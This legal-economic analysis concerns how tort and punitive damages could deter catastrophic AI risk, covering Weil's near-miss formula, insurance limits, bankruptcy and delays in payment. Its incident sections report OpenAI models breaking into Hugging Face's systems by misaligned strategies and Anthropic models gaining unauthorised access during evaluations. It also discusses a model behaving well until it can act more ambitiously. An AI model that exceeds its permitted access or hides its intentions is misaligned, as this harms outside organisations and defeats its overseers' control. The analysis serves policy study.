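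Here p is the same as q in the report's inequality, so dividing by p cancels q and restores the incentive that failed lawsuits take away. But it also makes the award larger, which worsens the problem of a developer being unable to pay.

Under this rule, a company that is certain to pay owes no punitive damages, however badly it behaved, while one that usually escapes liability owes them even if it was merely careless. A nine-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is enough if the chance of paying is at least 10%, and a one-to-one ratio is enough if the chance is at least 50%. The constitutional limits would therefore leave quite a lot of room for the multiplier if courts accepted the reasoning behind it.

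The Supreme Court has shown little interest in raising punitive damages to account for wrongdoing that goes unpunished. The jury in *Gore* set punitive damages at $4 million, apparently by multiplying the doctor's $4,000 loss by about 1,000 repainted cars sold across the country. Polinsky and Shavell's rule would give almost the same amount if only one buyer in 1,000 sued. The Alabama court halved the award because most of the sales took place in other states, and the Supreme Court rejected the remaining $2 million too. In *State Farm*, the Utah court defended the $145 million award partly by arguing that the insurer would be punished in at most one case in 50,000. The Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm to the people suing.

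### Making near misses pay for catastrophes

Dividing by p cannot help with a disaster that bankrupts the developer or stops the courts from working. Punitive damages after near misses are meant to address the risk of such disasters. Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the developer should owe these damages for the risk it took, even without malice or recklessness.

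A court would first have to decide which harms are too large to collect damages for. Weil said on AXRP that he used a $1 trillion threshold in the paper, though he understood that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for a developer that proved it could insure itself for more. Ordinary compensatory damages would still cover harms below the threshold.

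Next, the jury multiplies the probability of each larger catastrophe by the damage it would do. The probability is the one a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or released the system. Weil's follow-up essay, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, then divides the total among the people whom the system actually hurt:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

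S is one plaintiff's punitive damages. N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to collect damages for. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. A plaintiff who suffered twice as much as another therefore receives twice as much in punitive damages, other things being equal.

The final fraction reflects how closely the small harm is connected to the large one. EP is an elasticity that equals 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity for all compensable harms. Without this fraction, a developer could earn the same reward for a cheap fix that prevents an embarrassing small accident as for work that makes the system safer.

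However, because the weight is relative to the average, it changes how the charge is divided among accidents but leaves the total at N. If there is only one kind of near miss, EP equals EA and the weight has no effect, even if preventing that near miss does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Weil's usual illustration is an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and 100 people each suffer $100,000 of harm. In his Lawfare reply to van der Merwe and his co-authors, Weil supposes that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times the harm each suffered.

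That sum is right only if the near miss was certain to happen. If its probability was 10%, the developer's expected payment was only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The formula avoids this mistake as long as CT is the harm expected in advance. But the follow-up essay also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has done, which would reintroduce the mistake.

The same calculation for the invented developer starts with a catastrophe costing $16 trillion, about what the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States. Suppose a reasonable evaluator would have put the chance that a new model could cause it at 25%, and the chance that it would do so, if able, at 2%. Multiplied together, these give 0.5%:

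N = 0.5% × $16 trillion = $80 billion

Now suppose the model has a 10% chance of causing a near miss that does $10 million of harm. CT is then $1 million. If one company suffers all the harm, CP is $10 million, and

S = $80 billion × ($10 million / $1 million) × 1 = $800 billion

If the developer pays $800 billion one time in ten, it expects to pay the full $80 billion, but this requires a punitive ratio of 80,000 to 1. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the court could award only $90 million, and the developer would expect to pay $9 million for an $80 billion risk. On these assumptions, damages under current law would cover about a hundredth of a cent for every dollar of catastrophic risk, and only if the developer had been reckless.

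### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This real near miss was the unrequested attack with minimal economic damage that Amodei later discussed. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) gave it almost exactly the role that near misses play in Weil's proposal.

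Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power rather than immediately going to court, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Assuming a loss of $10 million, $100 million is also the most Hugging Face could expect from a jury that found recklessness and used a nine-to-one ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. The actual loss was hard to know at first. In late July, KQED reported that it was still unclear whether the intrusion had exposed customers' or partners' data.

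A lawsuit would have faced several limits on punitive damages. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the intruder is an autonomous agent. Even if it could, private plaintiffs can win only compensation and court orders under that statute, so punitive damages would require a claim under state law. Hugging Face would then need to show what OpenAI's managers knew. Documents about the incident might help, and more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve them, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that plaintiffs in cases like this would probably have to prove negligence, which is hard while safety norms are still forming. Proving recklessness would be harder than proving negligence.

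Hugging Face's best argument for a large award would rely on *TXO*. Investors valued the company at $4.5 billion in 2023. If Hugging Face could show that the attack might well have destroyed its business, a court could compare punitive damages with billions of dollars of potential harm. The court could not count harm that the same models might have done to others.

Weil's formula would count that wider harm, but the jury would have to choose between very different accounts of what happened. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw the attack mainly as a security problem and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. OpenAI calls the intrusion the most severe activity of this kind it has found from its models. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues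 that the lesson is about self-serving hype, which steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, rather than about AI going rogue. The Next Web similarly distinguishes between a machine that escaped on its own and an engineer who set up a test environment badly. N could be large if the machine escaped on its own, but if the setup was at fault, fixing it might remove much of the danger.

The threshold for uncollectable harm would also affect N. Amodei warned of a swarm that could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That possibility would count towards N with a threshold of $10 billion, but not with the $1 trillion threshold in Weil's paper, because the law would then treat the developer as able to pay for the damage afterwards.

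Amodei also worried about more capable models 6 to 12 months later. Weil's N covers only the system that caused the near miss, and he would assess a modified version separately. So even if the public learned a lot from the July attack about the dangers of the next model, OpenAI would not have owed punitive damages for those dangers until that model caused a near miss.

### Who would estimate the risk?

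If a jury put the chance of the $16 trillion catastrophe at 0.05% instead of 0.5%, the award would fall from $800 billion to $80 billion. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of ten.

Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk needs an estimate of that risk, at least implicitly. Regulators must make theirs before anything goes wrong, whereas a jury can learn from how a particular system failed. He suggests that evaluators estimate, for each route to catastrophe, whether the system could follow it and whether the system would. Adding up the results would give a minimum for N, since there may be routes nobody has thought of. Each side would bring its own experts, and the jury would choose a figure within the range a reasonable developer could have reached.

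Jurors must then use the accident as evidence of what the developer should have known without treating it as proof that disaster was likely, which people are not very good at. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested limiting jurors' discretion with a fixed formula that increases punitive damages for each danger sign present from a list. Weil considers the formula arbitrary and notes that many of the signs are matters of degree, but he would welcome a better one, which a legislature could write into a statute.

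He also argues that juries need not be accurate as long as their errors are not biased in either direction. This holds only if the developer can pay every award. Suppose half of all juries would award $1.6 trillion after the near miss and half would award nothing. The average award would be $800 billion, which is the correct amount. But a developer worth $1 trillion could pay at most $1 trillion, so its average payment would be $500 billion.

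### Preventing the near miss and not the catastrophe

Weil acknowledges that a developer might also respond by eliminating small accidents without making its models much safer. His formula is supposed to guard against this, because N stays the same when near misses become rarer, so each one that still happens carries a larger share. In his account, the developer escapes punitive damages only if it eliminates all compensable harm.

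The protection breaks down sooner, however, because the developer cannot pay more than it is worth. The following table keeps the catastrophe exactly as likely as before and changes only the chance of a near miss:

| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages owed | What a $1 trillion developer can pay | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $800 billion | $800 billion | $80 billion |
| 5% | $1.6 trillion | $1 trillion | $50 billion |
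| 1% | $8 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

The developer saves $70 billion in expected punitive damages by making near misses ten times rarer, even though this doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. The economists Chen and Hua reach a related conclusion in *The Economic Journal*. In their model, making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can improve welfare, even when it reduces research. But when research can target extreme risk separately, liability cannot produce the best outcome, and regulating that risk may work better.

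Companies would also save money by hiding near misses. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. If OpenAI had faced an award in the hundreds of billions of dollars, it would have had a strong reason to stay silent or settle privately. In a 2024 paper, Weil considers sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would avoid giving one plaintiff a very large sum for a modest injury. But that could make private settlements cheaper, because the plaintiff would give up only its own share.

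### Catastrophes without warning

Weil accepts that his method fails if near misses are too rare. As a rule of thumb, he writes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there are 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe. With only 10 near misses per catastrophe, they probably cannot deter the most extreme risks. In the invented developer's case, the ratio is 20 to 1, since the chance of a near miss is 10% and the chance of the catastrophe is 0.5%. If the developer could pay $1 trillion for each near miss, punitive damages could cover a $20 trillion catastrophe. If it could pay only $10 billion, they could cover a $200 billion one.

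Some near misses do seem to be occurring. Shortly after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, according to Cohen and colleagues. But such intrusions are weak evidence of how often a system that could help build a biological weapon would fail harmlessly first. The most dangerous models might also produce the fewest warnings because, as Weil himself notes, a model that better understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to do something more ambitious.

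He replies that such a model might still act too early or pursue a narrow goal that gives it away. Developers also don't need to see any near misses, as long as they expect a dangerous system would probably have one. He sees no strong reason to think warnings will be rare, but if such a reason emerges, he would consider requiring government approval before release, as with new drugs.

### Changing the law

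Weil does not expect judges to adopt his proposal on their own. He pointed out on AXRP that they have not adopted the rule proposed by Polinsky and Shavell, whom he called "much more prestigious people than I am". State courts would have to abandon the recklessness requirement, and the Supreme Court would have to accept the result. He thinks lawyers should make the argument anyway, partly because a defeat in court would bring the issue to legislators' attention.

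Legislation would solve several of these problems. A state could allow punitive damages for ordinary negligence, repeal its cap and require juries to consider catastrophic risk. Weil thinks a statute might also deal with much of the constitutional objection by giving defendants advance notice of the penalties they face, which is one purpose of due process.

Notice seems unlikely to justify a ratio of 80,000, though, and it would not remove the rule in *Philip Morris* against punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. A legislature might do better to set a separate statutory penalty, which courts have often judged under an older and more lenient test. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty against a railway that had overcharged a passenger 66 cents. At the same ratio, a $10 million near miss would bring a penalty of about $1.1 billion.

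## Working out how much could be collected

W in the inequality is the most the developer could pay. One can estimate it by going through the possible sources of money in roughly the order a developer would use them: insurance, then cash, then loans and new shares, and finally the company itself, which its creditors can take over in bankruptcy.

### The judgment-proof problem

Steven Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* is the standard analysis of firms that cannot pay all the damages they might owe. Shavell shows that these firms take too little care and do too much of the risky activity, because damages beyond their means do not deter them. They also have little reason to buy insurance. An uninsured firm with $1 billion of assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $10 billion of harm expects to lose $10 million a year. Full cover would cost at least $100 million a year, and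 most of that would cover harm the firm could never have paid for.

The problem is less severe under negligence. Suppose a developer can pay at most $50 billion in damages. For $800 million, it could take a precaution that cuts the risk of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1% and that any jury would accept as reasonable care. The precaution prevents $1 billion of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, it saves the developer only 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the developer from liability altogether, which saves 2% of $50 billion, or $1 billion, so the developer takes it. Shavell found more generally that negligence still motivates firms to take precautions when their assets fall somewhat short of the harm, but fails for poorer firms. In this example, it fails for developers that can pay less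 than $40 billion.

### What insurers would pay

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which is the best-known figure for a frontier developer. One of the newspaper's sources said the amount was significantly lower. All its sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face, according to a summary by Bipasha Dey of Reuters, which could not immediately verify the report.

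That figure is now more than a year old, but Allen (2026) still relied on it in a September paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Allen adds that the new specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. A $300 million policy would cover 0.3% of the invented developer's $100 billion award.

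Insurers offer so little partly because many AI losses could happen at once. An insurer that covers 10,000 houses in different towns can expect only a few to burn down each year. But if 10,000 businesses use the same model, one defect could harm them all. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the insurance broker that OpenAI used, has said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

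Insurers also struggle to set a price. Allen lists losses from false or fake AI output and from AI copyright claims. They range from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice by an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Developers know far more about their models than any underwriter does, and they keep some of the most capable ones from the public. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, a research body funded by insurers, applied the industry's nine usual tests of whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI failed three outright, including the tests for the largest possible loss and for how much more the customer knows than the insurer.

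Anthropic warned investors about the shortage of insurance in October 2026, in the prospectus for its share offering (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It said that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and, "potentially", of "the insurance industry in the aggregate" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also said that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

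The passage would be weak evidence on its own, because companies fill prospectuses with warnings so that shareholders can't sue over a risk they left out. But it agrees with what Kalinich says and with the amount of capital insurers hold. US property and casualty insurers together have roughly $1.1 trillion, which also has to cover hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure. A single $100 billion claim would use up about a tenth of it.

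Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, notes two more disclosures. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Even a $300 million policy that paid out in full would have left the company to pay $1.2 billion. Anthropic has also given some uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, such as those of a customer sued by a third party. Allen notes that the big developers commonly indemnify customers against intellectual-property claims but limit most of their other liability to a customer to twelve months of fees. Uncapped indemnities could become large debts, and the people owed would then compete with accident victims for the same money.

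Some developers may insure themselves. OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and funds to cover its own risks. Allen calls this a "balance sheet partition", because the money still comes from the developer. A captive could keep some cash safe for victims, but it would not change W unless it bought cover from outside insurers.

A rich developer with little insurance may still be careful, because its owners bear every uninsured dollar of damages themselves, as long as they have the money. If an insurer pays for an accident, the developer bears the cost only through its premiums, and an insurer that can't tell safe developers from dangerous ones can't charge them differently.

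### AI exclusions in other companies' policies

Businesses that merely use AI are losing cover too. For years most insurance policies did not mention AI, so an AI accident might fall under a general policy not priced for AI, which insurers call "silent" cover. According to Allen, a July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies. More money might therefore be available after an accident than the explicit AI policies suggest, at least until insurers replace the old wording.

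Insurance coverage for AI claims is disappearing quickly. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from a company's general liability policy. A narrower one removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. The third removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

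More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, by Allen's count. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among them, and state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover over an allegation that turned out to be false. Insurers don't always use the exclusions that regulators approve, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

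The gaps vary by type of policy. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, finds that cyber insurance is still the most reliable source of AI cover, while the broadest exclusions appear in policies that protect directors and employers. The Geneva Association compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of corporate policy and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Ordinary liability policies still covered a few of the risks, including bodily injury and damage to physical property, but two of the new standard exclusions remove cover for those two risks.

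Even a cyber policy might not cover losses caused by a rogue swarm. Some policies tie cover to the actions of a "user", and if a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover an AI agent acting on its own. In July 2026, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

None of this changes a frontier developer's wealth very much, but it changes who can share the cost of damages. Suppose a hospital uses a model carelessly, patients die, and a jury blames the hospital for 60% of the harm and the developer for 40%. If the hospital has no insurance and goes bankrupt, the patients' families may lose most of that 60%. In states that hold each defendant responsible for the whole loss, the families can collect the unpaid part from the developer.

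### Cash, loans and new shares

A frontier developer can have far more cash than insurance. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It could have paid a $100 billion award in cash and had $31 billion left.

But the company has plans for that money, including commitments to buy computing power that Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. A developer that paid most of its cash in damages might have to cancel chip orders and fall behind its rivals, so a $100 billion award could cost it more than $100 billion if it had to pay during the race. This effect strengthens deterrence, but the right side of the inequality doesn't include it.

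A developer without enough cash could borrow or sell new shares, as long as investors expected the business to be worth more than the claims against it. Suppose the business is worth $500 billion after the accident and the court orders it to pay $100 billion. New investors put in the $100 billion and receive a fifth of the company. The old shareholders keep the other four-fifths, worth $400 billion, so they bear the whole award. If the award were $600 billion, the company would go bankrupt, because nobody would lend or invest to pay victims who were owed more than the whole business was worth.

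### Why a $1 trillion valuation is not $1 trillion for victims

A company's market value is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Most of the money people pay for shares goes to the shareholders who sell them rather than to the company. Anthropic, for example, says on the cover of its prospectus that it will receive nothing from the shares its existing stockholders sell in the offering. If one of Anthropic's models later causes a disaster, those stockholders keep the money.

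A company's market value also tends to fall after a major accident, when victims need it most. BP's shares lost more than half their value in the ten weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. Halving the invented developer's value is therefore a reasonable assumption, but an AI company could lose more. Its value depends mainly on expected future profits, its customers can switch to a competing model, and its best researchers can leave. If a regulator banned the model that caused the accident, its weights might be worth very little to a buyer.

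However, only part of a fall in the share price reduces what victims can collect. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion loses no customers but has to pay $100 billion in damages. Its market value should fall by about $100 billion because investors expect the payment. Victims can still collect that money, so subtracting it from W would count the award twice. W falls only when the business itself loses value, for example because customers leave.

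Lenders and suppliers have claims as well. The share price normally allows for these, since investors expect future revenue to cover them. But an accident that drives customers away can leave the commitments in place without the revenue. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter series on the company's finances, traces some of Anthropic's commitments through other companies' filings, and they would affect victims in different ways:

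- SpaceX supplies computing power for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel with ninety days' notice. If Anthropic cancelled, SpaceX could probably claim only about three more months, or $3.75 billion.
- TeraWulf is leasing out a data-centre campus in Kentucky for twenty years. In bankruptcy, US law generally limits a landlord's claim for the rest of a lease to between one and three years' rent.
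- A separate company bought chips from Google with the help of about $35 billion of debt, and leases them to Anthropic. Victims of an Anthropic model could not have those chips sold to pay them, because Anthropic doesn't own them.

Bankruptcy law sets the order in which people are paid. Lenders with collateral are paid first, from its value. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by some wages and taxes. Accident victims usually come after that, alongside suppliers and bondholders without collateral, and everyone in this group gets the same share of what they are owed. In a liquidation, punitive damages rank behind the whole group, so a large punitive award may be worth nothing. Shareholders receive whatever is left.

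Suppose a disaster leaves a developer with a business worth $300 billion, and it owes $100 billion to victims and $500 billion to suppliers and lenders who hold no collateral. Each creditor receives 50 cents on the dollar, so the victims collect only $50 billion, even though the business is worth three times their claims. The other debts would have wiped out the shareholders anyway, so the victims' claims cost the shareholders nothing extra, and the threat of an award no longer deters a developer in that position.

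Limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested. Someone who bought $1,000 of shares can lose at most $1,000, however much the company owes. Courts occasionally make owners pay when a company was a sham, but they very rarely do this to investors in a real business. Limited liability can also protect a parent company. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and makes large profits from advertising, but victims of a subsidiary's carelessness generally cannot collect from its parent unless the parent was also at fault.

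### How PG&E's victims got their money

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, used all of these sources after its equipment started a series of wildfires. The worst, the Camp Fire of November 2018, killed 85 people. PG&E had about $2.2 billion of liability insurance for the 2017 and 2018 fires, less than a tenth of the $25.5 billion it agreed to pay.

PG&E's shares were worth about $25 billion just before the Camp Fire and less than $4 billion in mid-January 2019, when the company announced that it would file for bankruptcy. Using the lower figure as the limit on what PG&E could pay would have understated that limit by a factor of more than six. The shares had fallen so far largely because investors already expected fire victims to take most of the company's value.

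The bankruptcy filing halted the separate lawsuits and brought the claims before one court. PG&E then negotiated with each group. The victims' insurers took their $11 billion in cash, and local governments and other public agencies accepted $1 billion. The remaining $13.5 billion was for a trust to pay individual victims. To fund the plan, PG&E borrowed heavily and sold about $9 billion of new stock. It supplied electricity throughout the bankruptcy, which ended in July 2020 after 17 months.

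Individual victims got a worse deal than the insurers. Half of their $13.5 billion settlement was paid in PG&E stock, which was valued at $6.75 billion in the settlement but was worth only a little over $4 billion when the victims' trust received it. The trust began selling in 2022, after the price had risen, and by 2024 it had paid roughly two-thirds of the value of the claims it had approved. PG&E's lenders recovered nearly everything they were owed, and its old shareholders still owned about a quarter of the company.

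An AI developer's victims might do even worse than PG&E's. PG&E is a regulated monopoly, and investors who bought its new stock knew that millions of Californians would keep paying their electricity bills. The state had also set up a fund to help utilities pay for future wildfires, and PG&E could join only if it resolved its bankruptcy by the end of June 2020, which gave everyone a reason to settle. A developer whose model had just attacked thousands of businesses would find it much harder to promise new investors a steady income.

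### The limit for the invented developer

For the $100 billion accident, the possible limits look like this:

| What the developer could draw on | Amount | Compared with the award |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance, using OpenAI's reported maximum | $0.3 billion | 0.3% |
| The whole company at today's value | $1 trillion | 10 times |
| The whole company if the accident halves its share price | $500 billion | 5 times |

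The first row is the limit only if the developer has no assets of its own. The company's value today is an upper limit on any payment, because its owners cannot lose more than that. The best estimate of W is $500 billion, assuming that the share price halves because the business has lost customers and that other creditors' claims are small.

The developer can therefore pay the $100 billion award in full. It could also pay $200 billion if a jury added punitive damages equal to the compensation. Even if it had first fallen behind in the race and was worth only $0.5 trillion, it would have $250 billion left after its shares halved, enough to cover either award. The judgment-proof problem that worries many critics of liability therefore hardly arises for an accident of this size, even though insurers would pay almost nothing. But it would arise for a developer worth $100 billion, which would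 have only $50 billion left after its shares halved.

Larger disasters are another matter, because W is likely to shrink as the harm grows. A catastrophe that closed businesses across the country would drag down share prices generally, and customers and investors would probably abandon the company that caused it. The amounts left in this table are assumptions:

| Award | Value left in the developer | What it pays | Share of the award |
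|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $500 billion | $100 billion | 100% |
| $200 billion | $500 billion | $200 billion | 100% |
| $2 trillion | $300 billion | $300 billion | 15% |
| $16 trillion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 0.6% |

On these numbers, the developer would pay no more for a $16 trillion catastrophe than for an accident that did $100 billion of compensable harm. A developer that cared only about its liability would therefore have no reason to prefer a precaution that made the catastrophe one percentage point less likely over an equally expensive one that did the same for the smaller accident.

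A fall in the developer's value would further weaken punitive damages after near misses. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay the $800 billion award that Weil's formula produced. But if the near miss drove away enough customers to halve the company's value, the developer could pay only $500 billion. With a 10% chance of the near miss, its expected payment would fall from $80 billion to $50 billion.

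## Discounting for delay and for the chance of never paying

The hypothetical developer could pay a $100 billion award in full, but it would have to pay only if the victims won, and probably not for years. In the inequality, q accounts for the chance that the victims lose, and e^(−rT) accounts for the delay.

### The chance of having to pay

The victims first have to trace the harm to the developer's model. Then they must persuade the judge not to dismiss the suit early. Finally they must prove breach, meaning that the developer was careless, and causation, meaning that its carelessness led to the harm. Suppose the chances are 75% for tracing, 80% for surviving dismissal and 50% for proving breach and causation, each assuming that the victims have got that far. Then

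q = 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3

These chances are assumptions, because there is no record of wins and losses over large AI accidents to check them against.

Whether victims can trace harm to a particular model depends largely on how the developer released it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log users' requests, and a court can order the developer to hand over the logs. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can run a private copy. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack would then often struggle to show which model the attacker had used. This gives developers a perverse reason to publish weights, the riskier kind of release, although a jury in a negligence case might hold that choice against them.

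A judge can dismiss a suit before a jury hears it by ruling that the defendant owed the victims no duty of care. Judges do this partly to protect ordinary, useful business. A car dealer, for example, has no duty to check that its customers hold driving licences, even though some of them will drive badly.

The same reasoning could protect a developer when someone else misuses its model. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that makes sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to far more computers. He finds it highly implausible that the developer should pay merely because it released the model, and he thinks judges may need to dismiss many such suits early so that developers keep offering useful abilities. But he considers it indefensible to hold, as he says some people in the industry do, that developers should never be liable for misuse.

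Victims have a better chance when the harm comes from the model's own behavior. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the companies had been careless.

Some legal scholars expect breach to be especially hard to prove for AI, because nobody can fully explain why a model did what it did. Ramakrishnan thinks this worry is overblown, at least for self-driving cars. A court judging a carmaker looks at its policies, its release decisions and how many people die in its cars. The court doesn't need to understand the software, just as it doesn't need to understand an employee's brain to decide that the employer trained him badly.

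Gathering that evidence still costs money, which makes victims more willing to settle for less or not sue at all. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone, such as a chatbot urging a child to commit suicide. That would raise q for rogue swarms, but it would help less after misuse, when the model may have done what its user asked.

Causation is harder to prove, because after misuse the developer can argue that the criminal would have used another company's model. This argument gets stronger as rivals catch up. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2026 prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that within a year and a half there would be open Chinese models with hacking abilities like those of his company's newest model.

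However, judges often require less proof of causation when the carelessness is plain. Ramakrishnan's most striking example is a 1962 case about a sailor who fell overboard. He was last seen more than five hours before anyone discovered he was missing, and the captain chose not to attempt a rescue. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the appeal court made the shipowner pay full damages.

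Juries also usually decide breach and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of one helps with the other. That is why the example gives them a joint chance of 50%. Giving each a separate 50% chance and multiplying would yield 25%, which is probably too low.

Every step gets harder if a criminal carries out the attack with a model whose weights are public. If the chances of the three steps were 40%, 50% and 30%, q would be 0.06, a fifth of the figure in the example.

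Most lawsuits settle, but this need not change what the developer expects to pay. Once the victims have traced the harm, their chance of winning is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so both sides might agree to settle a $100 billion claim for $40 billion. The chance that the victims trace the harm is 75%, so the developer's expected payment is $30 billion, the same as without a settlement. Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier would cancel a low q by raising the award, but courts have not adopted it.

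### What a delayed payment costs today

The present value of a future payment is the amount of money today that is worth as much. If money earns 15% a year, compounded continuously, $1 grows to about $3.32 in eight years. A developer could therefore cover each dollar it will owe in eight years by setting aside about 30 cents now:

e^(−0.15 × 8) = e^(−1.2) ≈ 0.30

At 5% a year, money grows more slowly and the developer would have to set aside 67 cents.

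With a 15% rate and an eight-year wait, the award weighs

$100 billion × 0.3 × 0.30 ≈ $9 billion

That figure assumes the accident has happened. A precaution that makes the accident one percentage point less likely therefore removes about $90 million of expected liability, compared with $1 billion if payment were certain and immediate. The true reduction is a little smaller, because the developer decides on the precaution before the accident, when any payment is more than eight years away.

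The right discount rate isn't obvious, but the usual advice in finance is to discount a debt at roughly the company's borrowing rate. That is likely to be nearer 5% than the 15% investors might expect from risky shares. The higher return compensates investors for risks that a fixed debt does not carry. The chance that the developer goes bankrupt before paying doesn't justify a higher rate either, since min(D, W) already allows for it.

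The case for 15% is that a developer in a race may not be able to borrow as much as it wants. It can put each dollar it doesn't have to pay yet into chips and research, and it may expect a return far above 5%.

### How long large cases take

The *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in March 1989. A jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994 (Sarro, 2008, *U.S. Supreme Court slashes punitive damages*). An appeal court halved the award in 2006, and the Supreme Court reduced it to $507.5 million in June 2008. Exxon began paying that December, almost twenty years after the spill (Los Angeles Times, *Exxon must pay $480 million in interest over Valdez oil tanker spill*).

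A company earning 15% a year could have covered that final award by setting aside about $26 million in 1989, or half a percent of what the jury later ordered. But the long delay affected the award Exxon had most reason to fight, and Exxon paid many of its other costs much sooner. It spent about $2.1 billion on the clean-up, and in 1991 it agreed to pay the federal and Alaskan governments at least $900 million.

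BP took less time to reach its largest settlement but is taking longer to pay it. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, the federal government sued that December, and a judge signed the $20.8 billion deal in April 2016, according to ECO Magazine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Consent Decree with BP for the Deepwater Horizon/Macondo Well Oil Spill* spreads the payments over 16 years. At a 15% discount rate, equal, interest-free payments would have been worth about $8 billion on the day the judge signed and about $3 billion on the day of the explosion. The governments protected themselves against nonpayment. BP's parent companies guaranteed the payments, and the governments can demand the whole sum at once if the British parent becomes insolvent.

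Companies sometimes pay much faster. Within two months of the explosion, BP agreed to set up a $20 billion fund for damages, and suspended its dividend, after President Obama demanded it, according to Arab News' *BP shares down to 14-year low as oil spill lingers* (2010). PG&E emerged from bankruptcy 20 months after the Camp Fire. Anthropic settled the authors' copyright suit about a year after they filed it.

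Each of these companies had a reason to settle quickly. BP could hardly deny that the oil came from its well, and it needed the government's permission to keep drilling. PG&E had a deadline for joining the state's wildfire fund, and Anthropic faced a trial within months. A developer that could plausibly deny that its model had caused the harm would have more to gain from years of appeals.

The table shows what the $100 billion award weighs after different delays, with q at 0.3.

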